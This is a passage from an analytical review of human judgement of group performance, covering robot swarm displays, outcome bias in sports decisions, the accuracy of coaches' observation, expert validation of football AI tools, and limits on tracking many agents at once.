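If people perceive a swarm as a whole, a display may not need to show every robot. Seiffert and colleagues expected a picture of the swarm's general structure to work at least as well as one of all its members. Walker tested this with four displays. One showed all the robots. Another replaced them with an ellipse around the whole swarm, a smaller one around its middle half, and a cross at its centre. The other two showed only a few robots, either on the edge of the swarm or spread evenly through it. For 256 robots, the full display needs 768 numbers per update and the ellipse display needs 34.

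In the prediction task, people scored 51.2% with the ellipses and 50.5% with all the robots. They did worse with both displays that showed only a few robots. Walker then had 21 people steer a flock past obstacles to a goal. They got it there about equally fast with the full display, the ellipses and the evenly spread robots, but more slowly with the robots on the edge. The simulation also paused sometimes so that they could draw the swarm's outline and average heading. With the ellipses, they drew the outline as well as with the full display but did worse on the heading, which the ellipses don't show. A summary can replace the individual robots with little or no loss in performance if its designer knows which properties matter for the task.

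The pauses also allowed a more direct test of whether people who perceived the swarm more accurately performed better. People who judged its position and heading more accurately did reach the goal sooner, but the relationship was very weak. Each kind of accuracy accounted for about 5% of the variation in the time taken. Most of the variation came from other factors, such as the layout of the obstacles or the choice of route. People also did not know which display helped them most. They liked the evenly spread robots least, although they did worst with the robots on the edge, and their preferences did not correlate with their results.

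Walker's last experiment comes closest to asking people how well a swarm was doing. Twenty-two people guided 32 robots in a search for 100 hidden targets and rated their trust in the swarm from −10 to +10 as they went. Although the screen always showed the number of targets found, trust was more closely related to the robots' alignment. Variation in the robots' headings accounted for about 19% of the variation in trust, which was lower when headings were more scattered. The number of targets found accounted for about 4.5%, and that link could have been due to chance.

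Participants could see the score, but their trust still seems to have depended more on how the formation looked. Trust is not quite a rating of quality, and distrusting scattered robots can be reasonable, since a swarm whose members head in different directions may be about to break up. Extra information didn't correct this reliance on appearance. Half of the participants also saw lines between robots in contact with each other and a graph of the swarm's size and recent finds. They did not find significantly more targets than the others, and they reported a higher workload and trusted the swarm less in the questionnaires afterwards. Many found the additions unnecessary or distracting, and Walker recommends building such information into the picture of the swarm itself.

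Most of the people in these experiments had little or no practice with swarms, so experts might do better. The learning that Nagavalli and colleagues found gives that idea some support, but participants learned how one kind of swarm develops over time, which is separate from recognising its pattern. An operator who reports that the robots are flocking is probably right, but a report that they are doing well is harder to trust without knowing what they were supposed to achieve and whether the operator has watched this kind of swarm long enough to know what it does next.

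## Can observers separate good play from good results?

The people who steered Walker's swarms could see the score on their screens, but their trust depended more on how tidy the robots looked. People who judge human teams tend to make the opposite mistake, outcome bias, by letting the result decide how well they think the team played. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1988 experiment in which the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey documented this bias. Students knew each medical procedure's odds of success, but they still rated the decision about it higher when the procedure had worked.

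A result is some evidence of how well a team played, so to demonstrate outcome bias, a researcher has to know how much weight the result deserves. For most teams, nobody knows this. Football is an exception because analysts have measured both the play and the luck.

### How much one result reveals

Goals are rare, and many involve luck. German Sport University Cologne's *Quantifying the role of chance in professional football* (2021) reports that chance influenced half of all goals in a study of the English Premier League. Expected goals give a steadier measure because, as *Leicester's Tale* (2026) notes, teams shoot far more often than they score. Analysts estimate each shot's chance of scoring from thousands of earlier shots, using details such as the distance and angle to the goal and the body part used.

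The economist Jan van Ours converts expected goals into chances of winning. In *For What It's Worth*, van Ours (2025) assumes that goals follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur when only their average number is known. A team with λ expected goals then scores exactly k goals with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

Suppose one side creates chances worth 2.0 expected goals and the other creates chances worth 1.0. The first side fails to score 14% of the time, and the second 37%. Adding up the probabilities of every possible score shows that the better side wins about 61% of the time, draws 21% and loses 18%. A judge who assumes the better side always wins would be wrong about this match almost two times in five.

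Watching a few more matches doesn't solve the problem. A side that outplayed every opponent by this margin would still fail to win any of three given consecutive matches about 6% of the time (0.39³). Over a 38-match season, the chance of at least one such run is nearly 80%. Supporters would call the run a slump, even though the team had played equally well throughout.

Luck affects judgments more because the play behind a result is hard to see. Lionel Page, an economist who has studied outcome bias in football, says in a statement from the University of Technology Sydney (2019) that outcomes are "very observable, whereas processes are more difficult to assess". Processes are especially hard to assess in teams. A football score is just two numbers, but judging the play means assessing what 22 people did over 90 minutes, including runs that drew a defender away and never led to a pass.

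### Groups that heard they had done well

Laboratory experiments have tested whether being told a team's result changes how people rate its teamwork. In 1975 Staw had small groups of students work on a financial problem, then told some groups they had done well and others they had done badly, regardless of their actual performance. Members told they had done well described their group as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating than members told they had done badly.

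Guzzo and colleagues showed outside observers a recording of a group and told them how well it had supposedly performed. The observers' ratings also depended on what they had been told. This design improves on Staw's because people who watch the same recording and rate it differently cannot be responding to differences in how the group behaved. Martell and colleagues found the effect even without such information.

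These experiments are the most direct evidence on the question because they asked people to rate how a group worked together. They show that ratings follow reported results, but it is less clear that the raters gave those results too much weight. The raters had no reason to doubt the feedback and could reasonably infer something about the teamwork from it.

### When a result is fair evidence

Economists have a general form of this defence, which The Conversation's *Skill vs luck* explains through Bengt Holmström's "informativeness principle". Under this principle, people should reward an imperfect signal of performance to the extent that it is likely to reflect performance. If an employer cannot see how hard a team worked, it can be sensible to pay for results, even though luck affects them.

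The Poisson example shows when the principle applies. Suppose someone missed the match and knows that one side created chances worth 2.0 goals and the other 1.0, but not which was which. If one side won, it was the better side with probability 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.18), or about 77%, so this person should guess that the winner was better. A second person watched the match and correctly valued every chance. In this model, the score adds no information for them about which side created the better chances, so they would be wrong to change their opinion because of it.

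Relying on results is reasonable when the play is hidden, and less so the more of it a judge has seen. However, people seem to rely on results even when nothing is hidden. Jedelhauser and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Brownback and Kuhn in which people could observe both the effort and the luck of the person they were judging, and still punished that person for bad luck.

### Shots that hit the post

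To test this outside the laboratory, researchers need a case in which nearly the same performance can lead to success or failure. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, used shots that hit the goalpost or crossbar. A few centimetres can determine whether such a shot bounces into the net or back into play.

One study collected more than 13,000 shots that hit the goalpost in European league football, of which 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away. It matched each shot that went in with shots that didn't, taken from within 45 centimetres of the same place. The players who scored and the players who missed had performed equally well on average. Whether the ball went in was effectively random, so an observer could learn nothing from it about how well the player had played.

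Journalists gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match than the other players, and fans also rated them higher. Their coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. Judges who separated play from results would have treated the two groups alike. The scorers performed no better after the goal than would otherwise have been expected, so later performance did not explain the difference. The effect was greater when the goal was critical to the result of the match.

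The effect was also greater for up-and-coming players than for established ones. One would expect this if coaches were treating the goal as information, because they know less about a new player, so one more piece of evidence should change their minds more. Here the evidence was worthless, so new players benefited more from the same mistake.

In this design, the right weight for the result is known to be zero, so observers can't defend using it on the grounds that it is informative. A journalist might still defend a match rating as a record of what a player contributed, including lucky goals, but the coach was choosing a team for the next match and can't use that defence. A coach might say that goals usually reflect good play and that it isn't worth making exceptions for balls that hit the post. This rule of thumb may do little harm, but a coach who follows it is not separating play from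 results, even when the luck is obvious.

The evidence from shots that hit the post concerns individual players. Gauriot and Page did not measure whether the ball going in also led anyone to think the whole team had combined better. The bias could well be stronger for teams, because their play is harder to follow than a single shot, but this study can't establish that.

### Line-ups after a one-point loss

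Basketball coaches' choices of starting line-up are closer to a judgement of the team, because coaches are choosing a combination of five players. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price compared what coaches did after narrow wins and narrow losses. According to Price's summary in Behavioral Scientist, *The Blame Game*, coaches in over 20,000 NBA games were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had almost the same winning record over the five games before and the five games after. Coaches also changed their line-ups more after expected losses, which they should have learned little new from.

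A basketball coach has practically no control over how well opponents shoot free throws, so their success is a matter of luck for him. A team takes about 25 of these unobstructed shots per game and makes 75% of them, but the percentage varies unpredictably from night to night. In one game in 2010, the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 while their opponents made 22 of 24. Compared with average shooting, this cost Detroit about 10 points, and they lost by six. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. The effect is small, but there would be no effect if coaches judged only their own team's play.

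In an earlier version of the work, which studied American football, Lefgren and colleagues found that coaches changed their attacking strategy after a narrow loss even when the defence was to blame. The team's loss had lowered their opinion of the attack, although the attack had done its job.

Meier, Flepp and Franck, in *Replication* (2023), confirmed the pattern in the NBA and also found it in the top women's league, college basketball and professional American football. It had weakened over time in some cases, so coaches may be learning.

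None of this shows directly what the coaches believed. A coach may know that the loss was bad luck and change the line-up anyway, because players and fans expect a response. Journalists rating a player don't have to be seen to act, so this explanation is less plausible for them.

### Sacking the manager

Football clubs make a similar but much more expensive decision when they replace the manager, or head coach. Van Ours studied 264 managers whom clubs in the five main European leagues replaced mid-season between 2017 and 2025. He compared the effect of the points a team had won in its previous three matches with the effect of the points it would have won on average, given the chances both sides created. He calculated this average from expected goals with the Poisson formula.

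In all five leagues, clubs were more likely to replace the manager after poor recent results, but the quality of recent play had a clear effect only in Germany. Van Ours also controlled for how far the team's results since the start of the season had fallen short of bookmakers' odds. He notes that bookmakers presumably considered the quality of recent play when they set those odds, so this control may hide some of the effect of recent play.

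Jedelhauser and colleagues measured luck more directly, by counting how many key players a team's opponents had been missing through injury. A club counted as lucky if this number was higher than for the typical team in the same league at the same stage of the season. In data covering 149 dismissals in the same five leagues, a one-standard-deviation increase in luck reduced the chance of dismissal by about 28%, from an average of roughly 1% per match. Most of the effect came from bad luck. Unlucky managers were more likely to lose their jobs, but there was no clear sign that lucky ones were safer. Bad luck also had a larger effect when the club was further below its final position of the previous season. Boards could have looked up which opposing players were missing, so it is hard to argue that the results were their only information.

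A board can misread results again after it dismisses a manager. Clubs that replaced a manager whose recent results had been no better than the play deserved went on to win 0.24 to 0.42 more points per match, depending on the league. Results would probably have improved anyway, because a club tends to sack its manager when luck has been at its worst, and bad luck seldom lasts (an effect called regression to the mean). The board could easily conclude from the improvement that it had made the right decision.

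*Dust in the Wind* (van Ours, 2026) compared 31 manager replacements in the top Dutch league with seasons in which the same club had been about equally disappointing but had kept its manager. Clubs that replaced their manager improved by 0.21 points per match, and clubs that kept theirs improved by 0.38. The difference could have been due to chance, so there was no evidence that replacing the manager had helped.

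Some dismissals do seem to help. Flepp and Franck (2021), in *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, used expected goals to separate teams that had played badly from teams that had only been unlucky. Replacing the manager improved performance when the team had played badly. According to van Ours's summary of their finding, unlucky teams recovered whether or not the club replaced the manager. A board can therefore benefit from distinguishing bad play from bad luck.

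A club's board may also have reasons to ignore the difference between good play and good results. Van Ours points out that if a board keeps its manager and results get worse, everyone will blame the board, while if results improve, hardly anyone will notice. If it replaces him and nothing changes, it has at least tried. A board could judge the play correctly and still sack the manager, so dismissals are weaker evidence of misperception than the journalists' ratings.

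### Taking the luck out

In *Dealing With Randomness in Match Outcomes*, Brechot and Flepp (2020) propose a chart based on expected goals to help clubs identify teams whose results probably misrepresent how well they are playing. Their 2018 working paper compared each team's place in the league with the place it would have held based on expected goals. A team that is fifteenth in the table but sixth on expected goals has probably been unlucky, so its board should hesitate before making changes. The working paper also showed that expected goals predict a team's future performance more accurately than its recent results do, which is good evidence that expected goals reflect something about the team beyond luck.

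The Conversation's *A brief history of statistics in football* points out that expected goals take no account of who the striker or goalkeeper is. A team with an exceptional striker may score more than its expected goals season after season, and a judge who trusted the measure completely would attribute the extra goals to luck.

Dutch clubs seem to use some of this information, or at least to notice the same things in the play. Van Ours found that the quality of a team's chances over the whole season affected decisions about the manager roughly as much as its results did, but over the previous three matches only results mattered. He suggests that boards react more emotionally in the short run and take the play into account when they have time to reflect. The finding is tentative because it rests on only 31 replacements, but it suggests that people can partly separate play from results over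 a longer period.

Most groups have no equivalent of expected goals. Someone rating a committee or a rescue team can instead follow Evans's instruction to report only behaviour they specifically remember, but this doesn't help them decide whether that behaviour was good teamwork.

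## Does expertise make judges of team play more accurate?

Experience does not protect a judge from being swayed by lucky results, since the NBA coaches who changed their line-ups after one-point losses were experts. But a coach who has watched hundreds of matches might still notice more of the play than a novice, or know better which parts matter.

### What coaches remember

Researchers first tested coaches' memory, which they could check against video. Franks and Miller's 1986 test had 30 questions about one half of an international match, five on each of six kinds of event. Two decades later, Laird and Waters gave the same questionnaire to eight qualified football coaches who had watched one half of a Scottish league match. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

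| Kind of event | Students, Franks and Miller | Coaches, Laird and Waters |
|---|---|---|
| Shots | 55 | 95 |
| Passing | 27 | 70 |
| Set pieces | 71 | 60 |
| Goalkeeper contact | 33 | 60 |
| Crosses | 32 | 37.5 |
| Possession | 35 | 32.5 |
| All questions | 42 | 59.2 |

Laird and Waters compared their coaches with the participants in a 1986 study and concluded that coaches recall more because they know the sport better. The comparison is too loose to show this. The two groups watched different matches, and one match may have had more memorable shots. Laird and Waters's coaches also received the questions before the match and could take notes as they watched. It is also unclear who took part in the 1986 study. Laird and Waters describe the participants as physical education students, but a later account of the study says they were international-level coaches, who recalled 30% of the key factors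 in a match.

Of the eight coaches, the three who had coached for one year answered 71% of the questions correctly, and the five who had coached for two to six years answered 52%. Laird and Waters suggest that the newer coaches had learned more recently which events count as critical, but with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance. *Developing the art of noticing*, a guide from the FA, English football's governing body, cites the eight coaches' score as what "experienced football coaches" recall, although they averaged under three years of coaching.

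In *The observational analysis of elite coaches within youth soccer*, Nicholls and Worsfold tested six coaches who each had more than 12 years' experience in elite youth football. The coaches watched eight full matches and reported after each one how often ten players had passed, tackled, shot, dribbled and headed the ball, and how often these actions had succeeded. Although the coaches could take notes, their totals came to 38.8% of the actions on the video. They did best on shots (75.7%) and worst on short passes (35.2%).

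This doesn't mean that long experience makes memory worse. Each match had about 560 actions to account for, while the earlier tests had 30 questions. The score also compares only totals, so a coach who reported the right number of tackles may have remembered the wrong ones.

The coaches underreported successful actions more than failed ones. They recalled about 54% as many failed actions as the video showed, but only 34% as many successful ones. On the video, the players completed 80% of their short passes, but the coaches' counts from memory imply 68%, so a coach who relied on them would underrate the players' passing.

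A coach with that bias can still compare teams correctly. Suppose one team completes 80% of its short passes and another completes 70%, and the coach remembers 30% of each team's completed passes and 57% of its failed ones. The completion rates among the passes the coach remembers are 68% and 55%, which are both far too low but in the right order.

### Which team played better?

O'Brien-Smith, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the role of gaze behaviour and coaching experience*, asked 65 people to compare teams in four-minute videos of under-15 players in five-a-side games. After a practice clip, everyone watched four games and answered two questions about each. For two of the games, they judged which team had better technical skills and which was better at sharing the ball by passing. For the other two, they judged which team took up more space and which used the wide areas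 more.

The researchers checked the eight answers against measurements from the video and GPS tracking. The two teams in each game differed by at least 30% on these measures, so every question had a clear answer.

| Group | People | Median score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced football coaches (23 years of coaching on average) | 10 | 4 |
| Novice football coaches (2.6 years on average) | 11 | 4 |
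| People from other team sports | 16 | 4 |
| People from sports without teams | 28 | 3 |

For each question, people could name either team or answer "about the same", which was never correct. Someone guessing among all three options would average 2.7 out of 8, and someone guessing only between the two teams would average 4. The typical experienced coach therefore scored no higher than someone guessing between the teams. Coaches who often answered "about the same" may have been right more than half the time when they did name a team, but the published scores don't separate the two kinds of answer.

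The four groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.059), but coaching experience might still have made a large difference to how often people matched the data. O'Brien-Smith and colleagues estimate that group membership explained 7% of the variation in scores, with a 95% confidence interval from −1% to 27%. Their conclusion that experience had no effect is therefore too strong, and they themselves call for a bigger sample.

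Ten experienced coaches are too few to reliably show a modest benefit of experience. Suppose experienced coaches get 60% of such questions right and novices get 50%. With eight questions each, their average scores would be 4.8 and 4.0. For 10 experienced coaches and 11 novices, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6, so a direct comparison of the two groups would fail to detect the difference about three times in four.

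The coaches may also have meant something different from what the researchers measured. The researchers measured technical skill as the share of passes, touches, shots and dribbles that a team completed. A team that tries only easy passes does well on this measure, but a coach could reasonably prefer one that tries harder passes and loses a few. Similarly, a team can spread across the pitch without making much use of the wide areas, if the ball never goes there.

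This objection is weaker for the question about which team took up the most space, because the tracking measured nearly what the question asked. If different meanings explained most of the errors, people should have done better on the questions about space than on those about skill, but the researchers found no significant difference. They acknowledge that the view may have made judgement harder. The camera stood at a corner of the pitch, about three metres up, and people watched on a desktop monitor.

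Both experienced and novice football coaches shifted their gaze about 3.1 times a second while watching the games, compared with 2.4 for people from other team sports and 2.7 for people from sports without teams. The coaches also looked back at the ball and the player who had it more often than people from other team sports did. O'Brien-Smith and colleagues suggest that coaches use the ball as an anchor, returning to it after they check what the other players are doing. The coaches seem to have learned where to look, but their answers on this test weren't clearly better.

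### Whether coaches agree with each other

If experienced judges see a team accurately, they should at least describe it similarly. *Objectivity of match analysis in football* (2025) reports three studies of how coaches interpret match video, which they use to prepare for opponents. Coaches who watched the same footage agreed little, even on which formation a team had adopted or which player was the most striking in the opening play. Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.036 to 0.236, so agreement was at best modestly above chance.

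Coaches may disagree about the most striking player because their tastes differ. Formation is closer to a matter of fact, although players drift during a match and coaches may have different names for the same arrangement. The coaches' low agreement about formation therefore limits how accurate they can have been on average.

Experts agree more when they consider tactics in the abstract. In *Can Semantic Methods Enhance Team Sports Tactics?* (2026), a researcher, a coach and a match analyst rated how strongly attributes belong to different football strategies. All three gave the same rating in 163 of 280 cases (58.2%), and their ratings were within one step of each other in 89.6%. The scales and statistics differ too much from those in the video studies for a strict comparison, but the results fit the idea that football experts share a vocabulary for tactics and differ in how they apply it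 when they watch a match.

### Expert verdicts on corner kicks

Despite this disagreement, developers of football software often treat expert approval as evidence that their systems work. A well-known example is TacticAI, which Google DeepMind built with Liverpool FC. It predicts who will touch the ball first at a corner kick and whether a shot will follow, and it suggests changes to the players' positions and movement. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that expert raters had preferred its suggestions to the set-ups teams had really used 90% of the time.

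This figure in *TacticAI* (Wang, Veličković and colleagues, 2023) is based on ratings by five people from Liverpool: three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant. They know football well, but most of them don't coach it.

In the first task, the raters looked at 50 corners and decided which were real and which TacticAI had altered. Their average F₁ score was 0.60. This score combines two proportions:

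$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the aim is to pick out real corners, P is the share of the corners a rater called real that were real, and R is the share of real corners that the rater called real. If half of the corners were real, a rater who tossed a coin would score about 0.50 and one who called every corner real would score 0.67, so a score of 0.60 is hard to interpret by itself. The raters called real and altered corners "real" about equally often, which is more convincing evidence than the score.

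The raters also named the players most likely to receive each corner, and their choices differed markedly. Wang and colleagues counted how often a rater's choices included one of TacticAI's three most likely receivers. The raters fell into three clusters on this measure, two pairs and one person alone. The researchers think people with different jobs look at different features of a corner. Some raters may also have named more players than others, which would make their choices more likely to overlap with TacticAI's.

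The 90% comes from the last task, in which the raters compared 50 adjustments with the real corners they were meant to improve. They rated an adjustment +1 if it clearly made the tactic better, −1 if it made it worse, and 0 if there was no clear difference. The average rating was 0.7, and a majority of raters favoured the adjustment in 45 of the 50 cases.

Wang and colleagues also state that the raters agreed about the adjustments, because their average ratings did not differ significantly. But similar averages don't show agreement about particular cases. If one rater approves only the first 25 of 50 adjustments and another only the last 25, both average 0.5 but they disagree about every adjustment.

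Another result in the paper suggests that the raters did agree to some extent. The researchers averaged the five ratings of each adjustment and tested whether these averages were above zero. The test result implies that the averages had a standard deviation of about 0.54. If the raters had approved adjustments regardless of merit, the standard deviation could hardly have been more than about 0.32. The raters therefore seem to have liked many of the same adjustments, though a direct measure such as Fleiss' kappa would have shown this more clearly.

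Even full agreement would not prove that the adjustments help teams score or prevent goals. TacticAI moves one team's players and leaves the other team's in place, but real opponents would react. The raters also knew which set-up TacticAI had suggested, and their club had helped develop the system. Apart from the raters' approval, the evidence of benefit comes from TacticAI's own shot predictor, which estimated that defensive adjustments reduced the chance of a shot from 75% to 69% and attacking adjustments raised it from 18% to 31%.

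Testing TacticAI's suggestions in real matches would take years. About 24% of the corners in its data led to a shot. Suppose a club takes five corners per league match and uses the suggestions for half of them, and 30% of those lead to a shot. The club would need about nine seasons to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A trial that counted goals would take even longer, because goals are rarer than shots. This explains why developers turn to experts, but it also means that nobody has checked the experts' verdicts against results.

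### Football AI after TacticAI

*TacEleven* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of work from corners to open play and found that expertise did not help raters tell real football moves from computer-generated ones. The raters were 24 players, nine practitioners such as coaches, and three experts from the French club AJ Auxerre. In each of 50 situations, they saw a real move and a generated one side by side, and could say which was real or that they couldn't tell. A right answer scored +1, a wrong one −1 and "cannot distinguish" 0. Players averaged 0.00, practitioners 0.08 and experts −0.05.

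The three experts were harder to please. When the researchers labelled the moves and asked whether the generated one was better, raters as a whole judged it better 44% of the time and worse 27% of the time, while the experts judged it better 34% of the time and worse 41% of the time. The experts were more favourable towards longer moves with several steps, judging 41% better and 31% worse. Zhao and colleagues think that long moves are harder for people to devise, and that the experts' deeper knowledge let them recognise that the computer's versions were better. This explanation assumes that the experts were right. Stricter judges are not necessarily more accurate, and the labels may have influenced raters with firm views about computers in football.

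Expert endorsement is still a common test. Analysts and coaches from an elite professional club, including its set-piece coach, validated *A Machine Learning Framework for Off Ball Defensive Role and Performance Evaluation* (2026), which assesses how defenders perform at corners.

*Maximising the Set-Piece Return* (Groom, Groom and colleagues, 2026) uses a model instead of human raters to judge changes to corner kicks. A separate program, developed with Nottingham Forest, moves each attacker by up to two metres in each direction and adjusts the player's speed. The model estimates the probability that the first attacker to reach the ball will shoot. On 645 corners that were new to the program, its changes raised this estimate more than 99% of the time, by an average of 0.068 shots per corner.

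This score is consistent, but it isn't an independent standard either, because the program was trained to raise the same estimate later used to measure its success. The defenders also stay still, and no team tried the new corners in a match.

The model also assesses only a single instant, so Groom and colleagues suspect that it can't reliably distinguish two attackers working together to block a defender from two who happen to be standing close together. A coach who watched the seconds before the kick might see the difference at once. Expert judgment could add most to such a measure when coordination unfolds over time.

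### What skilled coaches do better

*Cognitive Processes Underpinning Soccer Coaches' Decision-Making During Competition* (Roca, Gomes and Murphy, 2022) provides the best evidence that experienced coaches see more. The study included ten skilled coaches, who had at least ten years' experience and worked in the youth academies of professional clubs, and ten less-skilled coaches with at most two years' experience. Each coach watched five clips from the first half of an under-19 match, thought aloud as if coaching one of the teams, and then said what they would do or tell the players at half-time.

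Descriptions of what was happening made up 72% of the less-skilled coaches' remarks, compared with 21% for the skilled coaches. About 28% of the skilled coaches' remarks evaluated tactics, such as the distance between the lines of players, compared with 5% for the less-skilled group.

To score the half-time talks, three expert coaches from a Premier League club watched the clips repeatedly and agreed on seven useful changes. Several concerned how the players worked together, such as getting more of them into the penalty area once the team had broken through the last line of defence. The skilled coaches named 3.6 of the seven on average, and the less-skilled coaches named 1.2. The difference is about three standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be chance even with 20 people.

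However, the standard was the opinion of other experts. The skilled coaches and the panel held similar qualifications and worked in similar academies, so they may have learned to give the same advice, whether or not it wins matches. The less-skilled coaches also spent more of their half-time talks assessing how the players had performed, and the scoring gave points only for proposed changes, so part of the gap may reflect knowing what a half-time talk is for. Even the skilled coaches missed nearly half of the panel's list.

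This result may be consistent with the near-chance scores that O'Brien-Smith and colleagues found. They told people what to compare, and experience may not help anyone estimate which team covers more ground. Roca and colleagues let coaches decide what mattered, and skill made a large difference. Expertise may therefore lie mainly in knowing what to look for and what to do about it. To find out whether this makes coaches' judgements more accurate, researchers would have to examine how teams play after following the coaches' advice.

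The gains of the coaches Miller trained suggest that people can learn part of this skill. His two comparison groups watched the same excerpts from seven professional matches without instructions pointing out the critical events, so the gains came at least partly from the instructions. Even so, the 36 coaches recalled on average no more than 40% of the information about how goals came about, and no more than 20% of what led to shots and missed opportunities to shoot.

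Learning to look for faults may also lead coaches to see faults that aren't there. In a 1993 experiment, Franks showed gymnastics coaches pairs of handsprings and asked whether the two differed. Experienced coaches were not significantly better than novices at detecting real differences. They more often reported differences that did not exist, and they were very confident even when they were wrong. Franks speculated that coaches' training disposes them to find errors. The experiment concerned a single gymnast's technique, but the youth football coaches who remembered failed passes better than completed ones may have had the same tendency. If it extends to teamwork, experienced coaches will report some real faults that a novice would miss and some that the team never committed, and their confidence won't indicate which are real.

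## How judging changes as the number of agents grows

The coaches who compared five-a-side teams had only ten players to watch, and the typical coach still scored no higher than someone guessing between the teams. A robot swarm or a simulated street can contain a hundred agents, and the number of ways they can affect each other grows much faster than the group does. Each of n agents can pair with n − 1 others. Counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

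$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten players form 45 pairs, the 22 players in a full match form 231, and 100 robots form 4,950.

Most of these pairs don't matter. Two cars on different streets, for example, have nothing to coordinate. If each agent has to fit in with only four others, ten agents have 20 pairs worth checking and 80 agents have 160, so the work grows in proportion to the group. But a judge doesn't always know which pairs to check. If two robots search the same room an hour apart, they waste effort, but a judge who checks only robots near each other would miss it.

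### How many moving objects people can follow

In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) tested how many moving objects people can track at once. Seven students kept their eyes on the centre of a screen that showed ten crosses. One to five of the crosses flashed to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. When a cross briefly turned into a solid square, the students had to press a key if it was a target. Because the crosses were identical, the students could recognise a target only if they had followed the targets from the start.

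With five targets, the students responded correctly 85.6% of the time, which is as well as someone would do by tracking about 4.3 of the targets and losing the rest. Later studies also tended to find a limit of about four. A second experiment made it unlikely that people check the targets one after another very quickly. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that this method would be right at most about 40% of the time in their display, but people were right 87% of the time.

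People can track more or fewer than four objects, depending on how fast the objects move. In *How many objects can you track?*, Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) let people adjust the speed of 16 circles until they could only just follow their targets. Going from one target to two lowered the top speed by 30%, and each further target lowered it again. People could follow up to eight slow circles, but only one at the highest speeds. They concluded that people divide a limited amount of attention among the targets. They also cited evidence that expertise and playing video games can increase the number of objects people can track.

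Researchers still disagree about the cause of the limit. *Tracking Multiple Objects Is Limited Only by Object Spacing* reports that large changes in speed made no difference when the spacing between objects stayed the same. On this view, fast objects are hard to follow only because they pass close to each other more often. Holcombe (2023), in *Attending to Moving Objects*, adds that the left and right halves of the visual field each have their own limit.

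Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, recorded brain activity while people followed four moving discs among identical ones. People identified all four in 97% of trials at the slowest speed and 82% at the fastest. But in the trials they got right, the brain's extra response to the targets was no weaker at high speed or when there were more discs to ignore. An earlier study from the same laboratory found that this response weakens as people follow more targets. Following more agents therefore spreads attention more thinly, but fast or crowded scenes seem to cause mistakes without doing so.

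On any of these accounts, a large group on one screen is harder to follow because there are more agents to choose from and they are closer together. Someone who follows four agents can observe the six pairs among them. Six pairs are 13% of the total in a group of ten, but only 0.2% in a group of 80. A judge who replays a recording can follow a different four each time, but would need at least 527 viewings to cover all 3,160 pairs among 80 agents.

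### How long raters look

Raters spend far less time than that. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) timed five people as they ranked 500 pairs of simulated traffic scenes by how realistic the scenes looked compared with their own driving experience. The table gives the average time per comparison, and that time divided by the number of agents and by the number of agent pairs in a scene.

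| Agents in the scene | Pairs of agents | Average time (seconds) | Time per agent (seconds) | Time per pair of agents (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | – |
| 10 | 45 | 4.9 | 0.49 | 0.109 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.8 | 0.49 | 0.052 |
| 40 | 780 | 29.4 | 0.74 | 0.038 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 42.1 | 0.53 | 0.013 |

Raters spent about half a second per agent in scenes with 10 or more agents, except those with 40. In the largest scenes, they spent about an eighth as long on each pair of agents as they did in scenes with ten. At the ten-agent rate per pair, a comparison in the largest scenes would have taken nearly six minutes instead of 42 seconds.

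The raters therefore can't have inspected every interaction individually. If they moved their eyes about three times a second, as the football coaches did, they had time for about 130 glances at two scenes containing 160 agents in total. The times fit two explanations. The raters may have looked only at agents close to each other, which would also make the time grow in proportion to the size of the group. Or they may have searched for one obvious fault, such as a car driving through another, and stopped when they found it.

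Tian and Goel say they ran the study under time constraints and call it "not exhaustive". They report how long the raters took but not whether they agreed with each other, so it is unclear whether the judgements got worse as the scenes became more crowded. The traffic model generates eight seconds of movement, so raters who decided in 0.7 or 4.9 seconds can't have watched two full scenes at normal speed. Realism also doesn't imply good coordination, since a simulated traffic jam can be very realistic.

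Tian and Goel estimate that one person would need about 633 days to make all the comparisons they used to train their model, or about two and a half years if these are working days.

Tian and Goel had software rank the scenes instead, by how closely each agent's behaviour matched recorded traffic. The software checks features such as each agent's speed and its smallest distance from other road users, then adds up the results for all agents. It doesn't examine every pair of agents either. Training on these rankings raised the model's realism score from 0.721 to 0.739, but that score uses the same features as the rankings, so it isn't an independent check. Tian and Goel don't report how often the software's rankings matched those of their five raters.

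Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, measured accuracy as well as effort. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours, and asked them to name the colour of the one drone that vanished partway through each clip. Accuracy depended partly on the size of the swarm in the previous clip. People did worse when the swarm had just grown by eight drones, and better when it had just shrunk by eight, than when its size had stayed the same. Changes of two drones made little difference.

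The evidence for the effect of large changes comes from 18 of the participants, and Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests, so the effect needs confirming. If it holds, raters who see small and large groups in random order will judge some of the large ones less accurately than raters who have had time to adjust to the group size. Noticing that a drone has vanished is also much easier than judging how well the others work together, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often detect the missing drone.

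### How many robots one operator can handle

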